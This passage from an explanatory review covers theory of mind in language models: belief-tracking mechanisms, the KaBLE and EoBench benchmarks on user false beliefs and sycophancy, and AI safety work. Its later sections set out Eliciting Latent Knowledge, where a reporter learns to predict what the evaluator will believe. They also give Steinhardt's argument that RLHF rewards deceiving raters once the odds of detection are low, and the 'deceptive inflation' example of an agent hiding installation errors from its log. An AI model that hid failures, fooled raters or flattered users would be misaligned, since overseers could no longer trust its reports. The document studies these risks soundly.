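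They suggest that the model works out what Carol believes using a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues described, then stores the result in the same format as a stated belief. This would connect the two studies, but they tested the step from seeing to believing only by changing the text and observing the model's answer. They have not located that step inside the model.

These findings all come from a few sentence patterns and colours, tested in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were accurate enough to qualify for the slot experiment on only one of five samples of passages, while the 14-billion-parameter model qualified on all five. One control also failed on the Qwen models, because copying a belief selector into a question already about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer when it should have changed nothing.

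### Paintings, yesterday and what might have been

People describe many things that differ from present reality. A cup that is blue now may be green in a painting, or may have been red yesterday. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same three researchers tested whether models handle these cases the same way they handle beliefs. They found a selecting part for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and used it unchanged on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is the part's effect on the kind of context it was found for, its effect on the other kinds averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models, and belief did not differ noticeably from the rest.

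This supports a general mechanism, but the transfer experiments used models with about 3 billion parameters. In their work on the red cup, the researchers had found that a 3-billion-parameter model couldn't reliably keep a belief and a conflicting fact apart. The same transfer in a model that can would be more convincing. A shared selector also doesn't explain how a model chooses among Anna's belief, a painting and yesterday when a passage mentions all three. Steele and colleagues leave open whether each has its own selector when they compete.

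Another of their experiments may help explain why models sometimes fail to use what they can state. A rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one part of the activations always changed the colour the model reported but never changed whom it chose under the rule. Changing a different part always changed its choice, but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The two were less separate in a second model. The experiment shows that a model can state one value while it reasons with another, but it didn't involve beliefs, so it is only a possible explanation of SimpleToM's results.

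### An old photograph and a copied list

Psychologists have long used photographs to check whether children who fail the false-belief task have a problem with beliefs in particular. Deborah Zaitchik published the false-photograph task in 1990. Someone takes a photograph, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. As with Sally's belief, the right answer is an earlier state of the world, but nobody in the story has to be mistaken about anything. (The photograph isn't really false either. It is just old.)

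Sahin and colleagues gave language models matched stories about beliefs and photographs, and a task in the programming language Python. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`, so later changes to `a` don't affect `b`. The line `b = a` makes `b` a second name, or alias, for the same list, so a change made through either name shows up under both.

| Task | Out of date | Up to date |
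|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice go to find the food truck? | She sees it on Elm Avenue and misses its move to Juniper Lane. Answer: Elm Avenue | She sees it move. Answer: Juniper Lane |
| Photograph: where does it show the truck? | Someone takes it before the move. Answer: Elm Avenue | Someone takes it after the move. Answer: Juniper Lane |
| Code: what is `b[1]` after `a[1]` changes from R to S? | `b` is a copy. Answer: R | `b` is an alias. Answer: S |

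In the small programming languages that Chandra and colleagues used to describe children, *knows* works like an alias and *thinks* like a copy.

Sahin and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, to separate heads that register that a belief is out of date from heads that carry the answer. They paired stories with the same answer. In one, a truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice isn't looking. In the other, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both. Copying a head's output from the first story into the second should change nothing if the head carries "Elm Avenue", but should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck was before, if the head carries "out of date". They used other pairs to find the heads that carry the answer.

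The heads that register a mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that fetch the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the researchers changed both the mismatch and the answer, they could predict each head's effect almost perfectly (correlation 0.98) by adding its effects from the two separate experiments. In Gemma-2-27B, a model from Google, separate heads also did these two jobs.

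They then compared the tasks by correlating the effects of all 1,920 heads in Qwen between tasks. In the next table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had the same pattern of effects in both tasks.

| Tasks compared | Registering a mismatch | Fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

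The heads that register an outdated belief overlap even more with those for copied lists than with those for photographs. These correlations can overstate the overlap, because most heads have little effect in any task and a few influential ones can produce a high correlation. Steering is a stricter test. Sahin and colleagues selected 22 heads that register outdated beliefs, pushed their outputs in a direction calculated from one of the tasks, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers.

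| Answers about | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Each row compares the shift in answers with the shift that the task's own direction produces. The direction learned from old photographs moved answers about Alice slightly more than the direction learned from beliefs did, and the Python direction had three quarters of the effect, so the tasks share a signal. Transfer to photographs and code was much weaker, so the model probably doesn't treat the tasks as exactly the same problem.

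### Out of date, or just earlier?

In all the stories about beliefs and photographs, the outdated answer is the first place mentioned and the current answer is the second. ToMi's false-belief questions have a similar flaw. The heads might therefore carry only an instruction to use the first place mentioned, and no information about whether Alice's belief is out of date.

Sahin and colleagues padded pairs of programs in the Python task with comments so that the right answer was at the same position in both, and the heads still had their effect. This rules out a signal about absolute position. But the answer still came from the original list in one program and from the later change in the other, so a signal meaning "use the earlier value" could also explain the result. In another test, they asked about an unchanged item, so the copy and the alias gave the same answer. The heads' outputs still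 differed between copy and alias, which suggests that they encode something about the whole list and not just which answer to give. However, this association was modest, and the outputs also varied with the item's position.

Sahin and colleagues also tried to show that the mismatch signal directs the later heads to the right place. When they added the signal to stories in which Alice had seen the move, those heads paid more attention to the old location than to the new one, but the model named the old location in only 31 per cent of cases. When they removed the signal from stories in which she had missed the move, attention shifted toward the new location, but the model still answered correctly in 94 per cent of cases. The signal evidently influences where the model looks for its answer, but other routes also matter. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

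A story with two moves would help settle what the signal means. If Alice sees the truck go from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane but misses its move to a third street, she will believe it is on Juniper Lane, which is neither its first location nor its last. Sahin and colleagues have not tested models on beliefs that change more than once, or on the varied stories of ExploreToM, where models often fail.

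### Memory, general machinery and the human brain

The same heads matter for false-belief tests and for a Python list. This is strong evidence, at least for these two models, that they don't pass the tests only by having memorised Sally-Anne stories. The results don't rule out a more abstract template, such as "something changed after this, so give the old value", as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. But a template that covers street names, hair colour and Python is already close to a general method.

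They contrast this with the human brain. Imaging studies have found that the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers conclude from this that people have machinery specifically for thinking about minds. The evidence is not entirely settled. In 2011, Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked whether the comparison with photographs tests theory of mind or working memory.

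Comparing brain activity during the belief task with activity during the photograph task cancels out whatever the tasks have in common, while Sahin and colleagues' correlations pick out what they share. Both people and models could have a general mechanism for outdated information as well as one specialised for beliefs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a statistically significant effect on registering outdated beliefs and only 19 on registering outdated photographs, so at least 30 of the belief heads did not reach significance for photographs. Many of them could be specific to belief, but this result doesn't show that they are, because the threshold for photographs was higher, and in Gemma the photograph task had more significant heads than the belief task.

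In a 2022 imaging study that they cite, activity in this brain area reflected what someone believed but not whether the belief was true. The mismatch heads do nearly the opposite, registering that a belief is out of date but not what the belief is. These heads are therefore probably not a counterpart to the human area, if models have one.

A general mechanism for outdated information also doesn't mean that a model lacks theory of mind. Before it can treat Alice's belief as out of date, the model has to infer that she missed the move. In the photograph task it has to infer that the picture came first, and the code requires knowledge of what `copy()` does. Only the inference about Alice requires an understanding of how people form beliefs. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token of the prompt, so they could easily have missed inferences that the model had completed earlier.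 In the stories of Bob and Carla, the mark that one character can see the other first forms at the visibility sentence, well before the question, so that sentence would be a better place to look for processing specific to belief.

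## KaBLE: when the user is the one who is mistaken

In the tests so far, the person with the false belief was a character in a story or a partner in a game, and the text usually supplied the facts. When a user is mistaken, the person with the false belief is asking the question, and the model has to supply the facts from general knowledge. For example, to help a confused student, an AI maths tutor needs to know both the right method and what the student wrongly thinks the method is. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), which tests whether models keep what is true separate from what someone believes.

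### A crusade against the Buddhists

KaBLE starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, medicine and mathematics. Half are true statements that the researchers checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half are false versions with key details changed (Dolan, 2025, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*). Each sentence goes into thirteen question forms, which makes 13,000 questions.

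According to one of the false sentences, shown as X in the table, Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. In fact, Urban II called it, and the Holy Land was under Muslim rule.

| Form | Question | Right answer | Right answer if X were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is it true that X? | no | yes |
| Verification after a stated belief | I believe that X. Is it true that X? | no | yes |
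| First-person belief | I believe that X. Do I believe that X? | yes | yes |
| Third-person belief | Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X? | yes | yes |

The first two forms are FACT questions and the last two are MIND questions. The model can write out its reasoning, but has to finish by choosing yes, no or "undeterminable".

The MIND questions take very little theory of mind because, as with Anna and the red cup, the prompt states the belief outright. A model that always answered yes would score 100 per cent on them, so good scores are weak evidence of understanding and the bad scores need explaining.

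Some of the other forms replace "I believe" with "I know". Nobody can know something false, so a user who claims to know that the Crusaders fought Buddhists has said something contradictory. According to Dolan, models rarely pointed this out and instead tried to verify the statement or rejected it.

### Right about Mary, wrong about the user

Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly confirmed what the user believed 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. They published a larger version of the study, covering 24 models, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. In that version, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent on true beliefs to 14.4 per cent on false ones. The models often corrected the claim when asked only whether the user believed it.

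They did much better when the believer was someone else. In the 2024 paper, models acknowledged 80.7 per cent of false beliefs in the third person and 54.4 per cent in the first. For the newer models in the journal version, meaning GPT-4o and those released after it, Dolan gives 95 per cent in the third person and 62.6 per cent in the first. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, compares how far accuracy fell when the belief was false:

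| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that X" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| "Mary believes that X" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

By this measure, newer models have almost stopped making the mistake about Mary but still make it about the user nearly as often as older models did.

"Newer" here means models from May 2024 onwards, which are old by now. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the first-person test on ten open models, including four versions of Qwen 3.5, released in 2026. The last column shows the results when they told the model that its job was not to check facts.

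| Model | True beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed | False beliefs confirmed, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Two of the newest models have the lowest scores here, so the problem has not consistently faded with time. Larger models did better within the Llama and Gemma families, but size is not the only factor. The largest Qwen model did about as badly as the 9-billion-parameter one, and the much larger DeepSeek R1 had done worse than either. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models, so these results can't be extended to the strongest systems of late 2026.

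### Is it wrong to correct someone?

The results look like a reality default, but they also have a more charitable interpretation. Hardly anyone says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" A listener who assumes the question has a purpose may well conclude that the speaker wants to know whether X is true. Older children may fail true-belief tasks for a similar reason. On this interpretation, a model that corrects the user has identified the user's belief and offers the correction as a helpful answer.

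Training could easily encourage this interpretation. Dolan reports that the researchers suspect training for accuracy and helpfulness has given models a "corrective" bias, and the results on the verification questions are consistent with that. GPT-3.5 recognised nearly 90 per cent of the true statements but less than half of the false ones, while OpenAI's o1 recognised 94.4 per cent of the true statements and 98.2 per cent of the false ones. A model that has become good at spotting falsehoods may also look for them when the user hasn't asked it to.

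Comparing first-person and third-person beliefs helps to test this objection. "Mary believes that X. Does Mary believe that X?" is just as odd, and the belief is again false. A model that couldn't represent false beliefs should fail both forms. The newer models answer the question about Mary correctly 95 per cent of the time, so something else must cause their errors about the user's beliefs. Correcting the user makes sense because the user can benefit from it, whereas Mary isn't part of the conversation.

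This supports the objection for newer models, but less so for older ones, which also had some trouble with Mary. Even for newer models, the comparison shows only that the difficulty is specific to users. Helpfulness is one possible cause. Another is that models have had more practice with mistaken third parties, because stories contain many characters who are wrong.

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs also depended on wording, falling from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent when the question was "Do I *really* believe that X?" Dolan presents this as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching. But "really" changes the question, because it prompts the user to reconsider. The Sally-Anne test also uses "really" to mark the question about reality.

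The objection is weaker against a more natural example from James Zou, the study's senior author. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. He says the model asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth, but doesn't acknowledge his belief. His question can't be an indirect way of asking whether the claim is true. The reply "You said 10 per cent, but that's a myth" would have both answered it and corrected him.

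The same goes for KaBLE's multiple-choice format, which leaves a model room to explain that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule and still finish with "yes". The charitable interpretation explains why models finish with "no" instead, but "no" is still a false answer to the question as written.

### "Your job is not fact checking"

Nguyen and Salim tested the objection more directly by looking at the models' written reasoning. They used another language model to sort 9,000 explanations by their main strategy. In about 43 per cent, the model checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time with this strategy and 75.8 per cent of the time with others. Gemma 3 12B, for example, mistook the Crusade question for a FACT question. In its explanation, it wrote that the question "asks if the statement within it is true", corrected the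 pope and the religion, and answered no.

This correlation could arise because some prompts invite checking and are also harder for other reasons. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. They averaged the results over all ten models. The first two columns of figures combine the results for *believe*, *think*, *suppose* and *am certain*.

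| Instruction | Belief, X is true | Belief, X is false | "I seriously doubt that X", X is true | "I seriously doubt that X", X is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 48.3% | 54.4% | 69.1% |
| Must check facts | 84.4% | 37.2% | 43.6% | 61.2% |
| May check facts | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| Must not check facts | 94.5% | 80.7% | 78.1% | 80.6% |

Forbidding fact-checking raised the score on false beliefs by 32 points, so the models could usually answer the question once they knew it was about the user's belief. The instruction helps them a lot because it also tells them to answer the question about the user's stated belief. But that reminder can't account for the whole improvement, because the instruction that requires fact-checking contains nearly the same phrase, and accuracy fell with it.

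The pattern reverses for doubt. A user who says "I seriously doubt that X" and asks "Do I seriously doubt that X?" should again get a yes, but without any added instruction, models answered yes less often when X was true. They seem to have been assessing whether the doubt was justified. If they had simply tended to avoid confirming anything connected with a falsehood, they would have done worse on the false claims here too.

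Across 18 ways of expressing a belief, the gap between true and false claims ranged from 50 points in favour of true claims, for "I vaguely remember", to 14 points in favour of false ones, for "I seriously doubt". KaBLE's own verb, "believe", was in between at 28. The 50-point gap may exaggerate the problem because "remember", like "know", normally implies that what follows is true, so there is a case for telling a user that they can't remember a crusade against Buddhists. "I am certain" doesn't imply this, and its gap was 49 points.

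The user's stated confidence produced a sharper change. When the user claimed to be between 0 and 80 per cent confident, the five largest models were at least 73 per cent accurate on both true and false claims. At 100 per cent confidence, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true ones hardly changed. A model that couldn't separate a user's belief from the facts should have had trouble at 80 per cent as well. A false claim made with complete confidence is the most obvious one to correct, which again fits the charitable interpretation.

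These experiments make KaBLE poor evidence that current models can't represent a user's false belief. They also show that many models need prompting to report that belief, much as models on SimpleToM needed a reminder that Mary didn't know about the mould.

### When the user's belief changes the facts

The opposite error is sycophancy, where the user asks a FACT question and the model's answer shifts towards what the user has said they believe. Training on human approval can encourage this, since people tend to like being agreed with. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Some of their questions were about politics or philosophy, where there may be no agreed fact for the model to get wrong.

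*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl et al., 2026) introduces EoBench, a test that uses factual questions. It takes 3,462 facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and replaces each right answer with a wrong one. It then expresses each false claim in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. Some are plain assertions, while others appeal to an authority, report a rumour or take the claim for granted ("Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?").

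After each statement, the model answers two yes-or-no questions, one about Paris and one about London. It counts as having accepted the false claim only if it says no to Paris and yes to London, so a model that says yes to everything doesn't count.

Du and colleagues tested 18 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models accepted the false claims less often than smaller ones, and models with instruction training accepted them less often than those without. This doesn't contradict the 2022 finding, because a larger model may have learned more facts that help it reject false claims and still agree with a user's politics. The results also suggest that a model can accept a false claim without any training on human approval. In the text a model is trained to continue, passages often stay consistent with their opening sentences.

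Wording again made a difference. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appeals to authority, formal language and the tone used with small children were especially persuasive. Tentative claims and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") were among the least persuasive. So models are somewhat less likely to adopt a claim when the sentence marks it as one person's opinion, which is sensible. Accepting the claim isn't always an error, though. One of the 19 forms is "Suppose London is the capital of France", and a user who says that probably wants the model to play along.

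A model can also go along with a mistake it is able to recognise. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well models reject a false assumption in a question with how well they judge whether someone else's answer has rejected it. Many models, especially open ones, were better at judging than at answering. GPT-4o did about equally well at both on one set of questions but was better at judging on a harder set.

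### One answer is not enough

Suppose a user believes that London is the capital of France. The two errors are then mirror images:

| Question asked | Model answers from the facts | Model answers from the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Is London the capital of France? (FACT) | no, which is right | yes, which is sycophancy |
| Do I believe that London is the capital of France? (MIND) | no, which wrongly denies the belief | yes, which is right |

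When a user's belief is false, a model that gives the same answer whether it is asked what is true or what the user believes will get one of the two questions wrong. Making the model more deferential or more insistent on accuracy only changes which one. As with Sally, a true belief would not reveal this weakness, because both questions would have the same answer. To answer both correctly, a system has to work out what is true and what the user thinks, then choose between them according to the question.

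Nguyen and Salim's figures show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. They also asked the FACT question straight after the stated belief: "I believe that X. Is it true that X?" These scores are averages over true and false claims.

| Model | "Do I believe that X?" | "Is it true that X?" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 64.7% | 89.6% |
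| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 90.6% |

Gemma was far better than Qwen at confirming what the user believed and worse at saying whether that belief was true. Some of Gemma's factual errors may be sycophancy and others ignorance, but we can't tell which because Nguyen and Salim didn't also ask the same questions without the user's belief. Llama did well on both tasks, so a model can be good at one without being bad at the other.

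If a model ignored which question it was asked, its two scores on false claims could not add up to more than 100 per cent, because any answer that was right for one question would be wrong for the other. Llama 3.1 8B scored 59 per cent on belief and 83 per cent on truth, a total of 142, so it was already separating the questions to some extent. The researchers then weakened the model's attention to the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. Its belief score rose to 71 per cent, and its truth score fell only to 80. If the change had simply made the model more likely to say yes, the truth score should have fallen much further. None of the other nine models improved by more than about a percentage point, so this is not yet a general remedy.

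Forbidding fact-checking works better, but Nguyen and Salim point out that it could also suppress corrections that users need. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Toulouse Business School, suggests instead that the model first register what the user believes, then check it against the facts. The tutor could then identify the student's mistake before explaining the right method.

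## Eliciting latent knowledge: reporting the facts or predicting the evaluator's belief

If a user thinks that London is the capital of France, anyone can look up the right answer, but people can't check an answer this way when it depends on information that only the system has. They have to judge the answer by how convincing it looks, and a system trained on those judgements may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. By "latent knowledge" they mean information that a system uses but doesn't report.

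"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" appeared a year before Sap and colleagues introduced the labels FACT and MIND, and it gives a safety reason for distinguishing the two. In its argument, only the system knows the facts, and the observer is the evaluator, the person who marks the system's answers during training.

### A diamond that looks safe

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes what the camera shows now and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate how good the predicted videos look, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video would be rated highest.

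Some plans that look excellent on video are bad. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to rely on the video.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for whatever keeps the picture there. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues say, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too, so Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If it honestly answers no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

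### Full marks for two different methods

To get such answers, they would add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. Training it requires questions with known answers. The obvious approach is to train it on situations where people can be sure what happened, for example because a much weaker AI is running the vault, and hope that the reporter stays honest in harder ones.

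This training could produce a *direct translator*, which uses the predictor's calculations to report where the diamond is. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator converts the diamond's position into the description that fits.

The training could also produce a *human simulator*. This reporter takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. It answers a MIND question about the evaluator, even though the evaluator asked a FACT question about the diamond.

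Here are four possible training cases. In each one, the question is whether the diamond is in the room.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Evaluator's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief covers the lens with an obvious photograph, then takes it | a photograph with visible edges | no | no | no |
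| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | diamond | yes (wrong) | no | yes |

Both reporters match the labels in the first three cases, so training on cases like these gives no reason to prefer either. Psychologists avoided this problem by using cases where someone has a false belief. That doesn't help here, because the person with the false belief also labels the cases. In the fourth case, the direct translator's correct answer about the diamond is therefore marked wrong.

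Suppose the training data has 10,000 questions and the evaluators are fooled on 50 of them. The human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,950. The human simulator gains this advantage only when the evaluators' mistakes are predictable. If an evaluator presses the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict the error, so both fail to match that label.

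Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside in their main argument. They think it is worrying enough that both reporters fit perfect labels equally well, because nobody can then predict which one training will produce. The difference would show up later, when a stronger AI runs the vault. That AI searches for plans that look good on video, so if some of those plans involve a perfect fake, the human simulator will approve them.

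### Remedies and their counterexamples

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas through a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a situation in which that training would still produce a human simulator. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because the goal is a method that keeps working however capable the systems become.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the results. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, while the observers happen to check three others and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observers gets the answer wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate an unusually thorough person who checks all hundred. It would do as well as the direct translator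 in training, because the operator can't use a weakness that no person could think of. A superhuman AI might use such a weakness, for example by exploiting physical effects in transistors that people don't understand, and this reporter would then answer that the diamond is safe even if it were gone.

AI assistants could help people understand more and so label harder cases. The breaker replies that training a neural network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than explaining them to people. The AI running the vault could then still understand more than any human team with similar computing power.

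Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty should therefore favour the translator, at least while the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, the definitions can grow too, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, even a question about how many people are in the room may need a very long translation. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

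The failed remedy most relevant to the Sally-Anne test is based on timing. The predictor presumably computes the robber's theft of the diamond first and the camera's view of the room later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, whereas the human simulator needs the finished video. A penalty for reading the later stages of the computation should therefore favour the translator.

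In the counterexample, a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the evaluator is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber might still not steal it. A reporter can therefore finish sooner if it answers yes whenever the diamond will be safe *or* the evaluator will think so. If that shortcut ever saves time during training, the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

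Other people's proposals ran into similar trouble. Some tried to detect a human simulator by checking whether it adapts easily to other predictions about people, such as how sure they are of their own judgements. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a scrambled human simulator that gives the same answers but is useless for anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating directly, the scrambled simulator may still be simpler than the direct translator.

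These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work. They don't show that any remedy would fail on a real system, and some of the counterexamples require a predictor unlike any that exists. Christiano put the chance that a solution could work even in the worst case at about 50 per cent. If they had to use a powerful AI tomorrow, Christiano and his coauthors would combine several imperfect methods. They would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any one reported tampering, since a reporter that raises an alarm where a person wouldn't is probably not just imitating people. This would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

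### When misleading the evaluator pays

The vault example shows that training could reward a system for predicting the evaluator's belief. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued that such predictions would earn more reward as models improved. He was discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. Steinhardt counts a model's behaviour as deceptive if it fools the supervisor instead of doing the task and earns at least as much reward as doing the task would, whether or not the model intends anything.

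In his example, people rate outputs from 1 to 7. A typical good answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that someone catches gets 1. If *p* is the chance that nobody notices, the average score for deceiving is

6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5.5*p*.

This is more than 6 only if *p* is greater than 5/5.5, or about 91 per cent.

| Chance that nobody notices | Average score for deceiving | Average score for a good answer |
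|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.75 | 6 |
| 90% | 5.95 | 6 |
| 92% | 6.06 | 6 |
| 100% | 6.50 | 6 |

A model that could fool people 90 per cent of the time would do best by never trying to, but a slight improvement in that ability would make it best to try every time. Steinhardt concluded that blatant deception could appear quite suddenly, in models whose predecessors had shown almost none. He expected the change to be less abrupt in practice, because some questions make deception easier than others.

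He thought several trends would raise *p*. More ratings give a model more evidence of what its raters overlook, and more training text may give it a better theory of mind. Long conversations let it adapt to one person's politics, background and fears. A model that can act online could also change what a rater finds when checking an answer. It might create fake accounts, post the rater's mistaken view on a forum and cite the post as evidence.

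The threshold depends on the numbers, which are only illustrative. If a task is so hard that honest attempts average 5, deception scores better than honesty once it works 73 per cent of the time. This is worrying because people also find answers to hard questions the hardest to check. However, deception's advantage at 92 per cent in the original example is only 0.06 of a point, which is small enough for noise in human ratings to hide. Training can also reward only the deceptions that a model tries. This makes the sudden switch less plausible, but a model that better predicts what its raters will believe can still get more reward by misleading them.

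Steinhardt cited Sap and colleagues, among others, as evidence that basic theory of mind emerges with scale. Their paper is an odd choice, because they stressed GPT-3's failures and doubted that scale alone would fix them. GPT-5's success at giving Olivia a false belief about the laptop supports his premise much better, though it came two years after he wrote.

### The error message that nobody sees

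Even a careful evaluator can be misled. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically for evaluators who reason sensibly but see only part of what an AI agent does. In its main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which always works, and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. It can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, so the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the installation failed, even though the agent has access to that information.

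Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. The evaluator assigns the driver a value of 1, adds 10 for a working CUDA installation, and subtracts 5 for a failed one. Hiding the failure subtracts another 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

| What happens after the driver is installed | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value in the evaluator's estimate |
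|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs correctly | success | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the agent leaves the error visible | an error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent doesn't try | nothing | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1, the two outcomes that the evaluator can't tell apart. An agent that leaves its errors visible is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator's estimates also average 3.5. An agent that hides its errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 on average, but the evaluator's estimates average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF learns from the estimates, so it selects the agent that hides its errors.

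When the log doesn't show whether a failure occurred, the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50 per cent. Hiding errors would stop being advantageous only if this estimate rose above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its performance by more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. They also define the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its performance. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how hard last week's work was, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

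They prove that these are the only ways for this kind of training to go wrong, provided that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. The idea behind the proof is simple. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training picks a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The gap between its apparent value and its true value must then be larger than the best policy's. This can happen only if the overestimate goes up, which is deceptive inflation, the underestimate goes down, which is overjustification, or both.

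This argument does not require the agent to have a theory of mind. An agent that happens to find the command for hiding errors and gets higher ratings will keep using it, much as the simple learning program in Rock, Paper, Scissors kept playing whatever had won. Steinhardt argues that an agent with a good model of the evaluator could find such tricks more easily, including ones that work on a particular person.

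The proof assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the agent generally behaves. An evaluator who knew that this agent always hides its errors, and who reasoned perfectly, would rate it correctly even from a log that doesn't mention them. Real evaluators fall between these two cases. They can learn from experience that a log with no mention of errors is a bad sign, but they can't know how a model generally behaves while training is still changing it.

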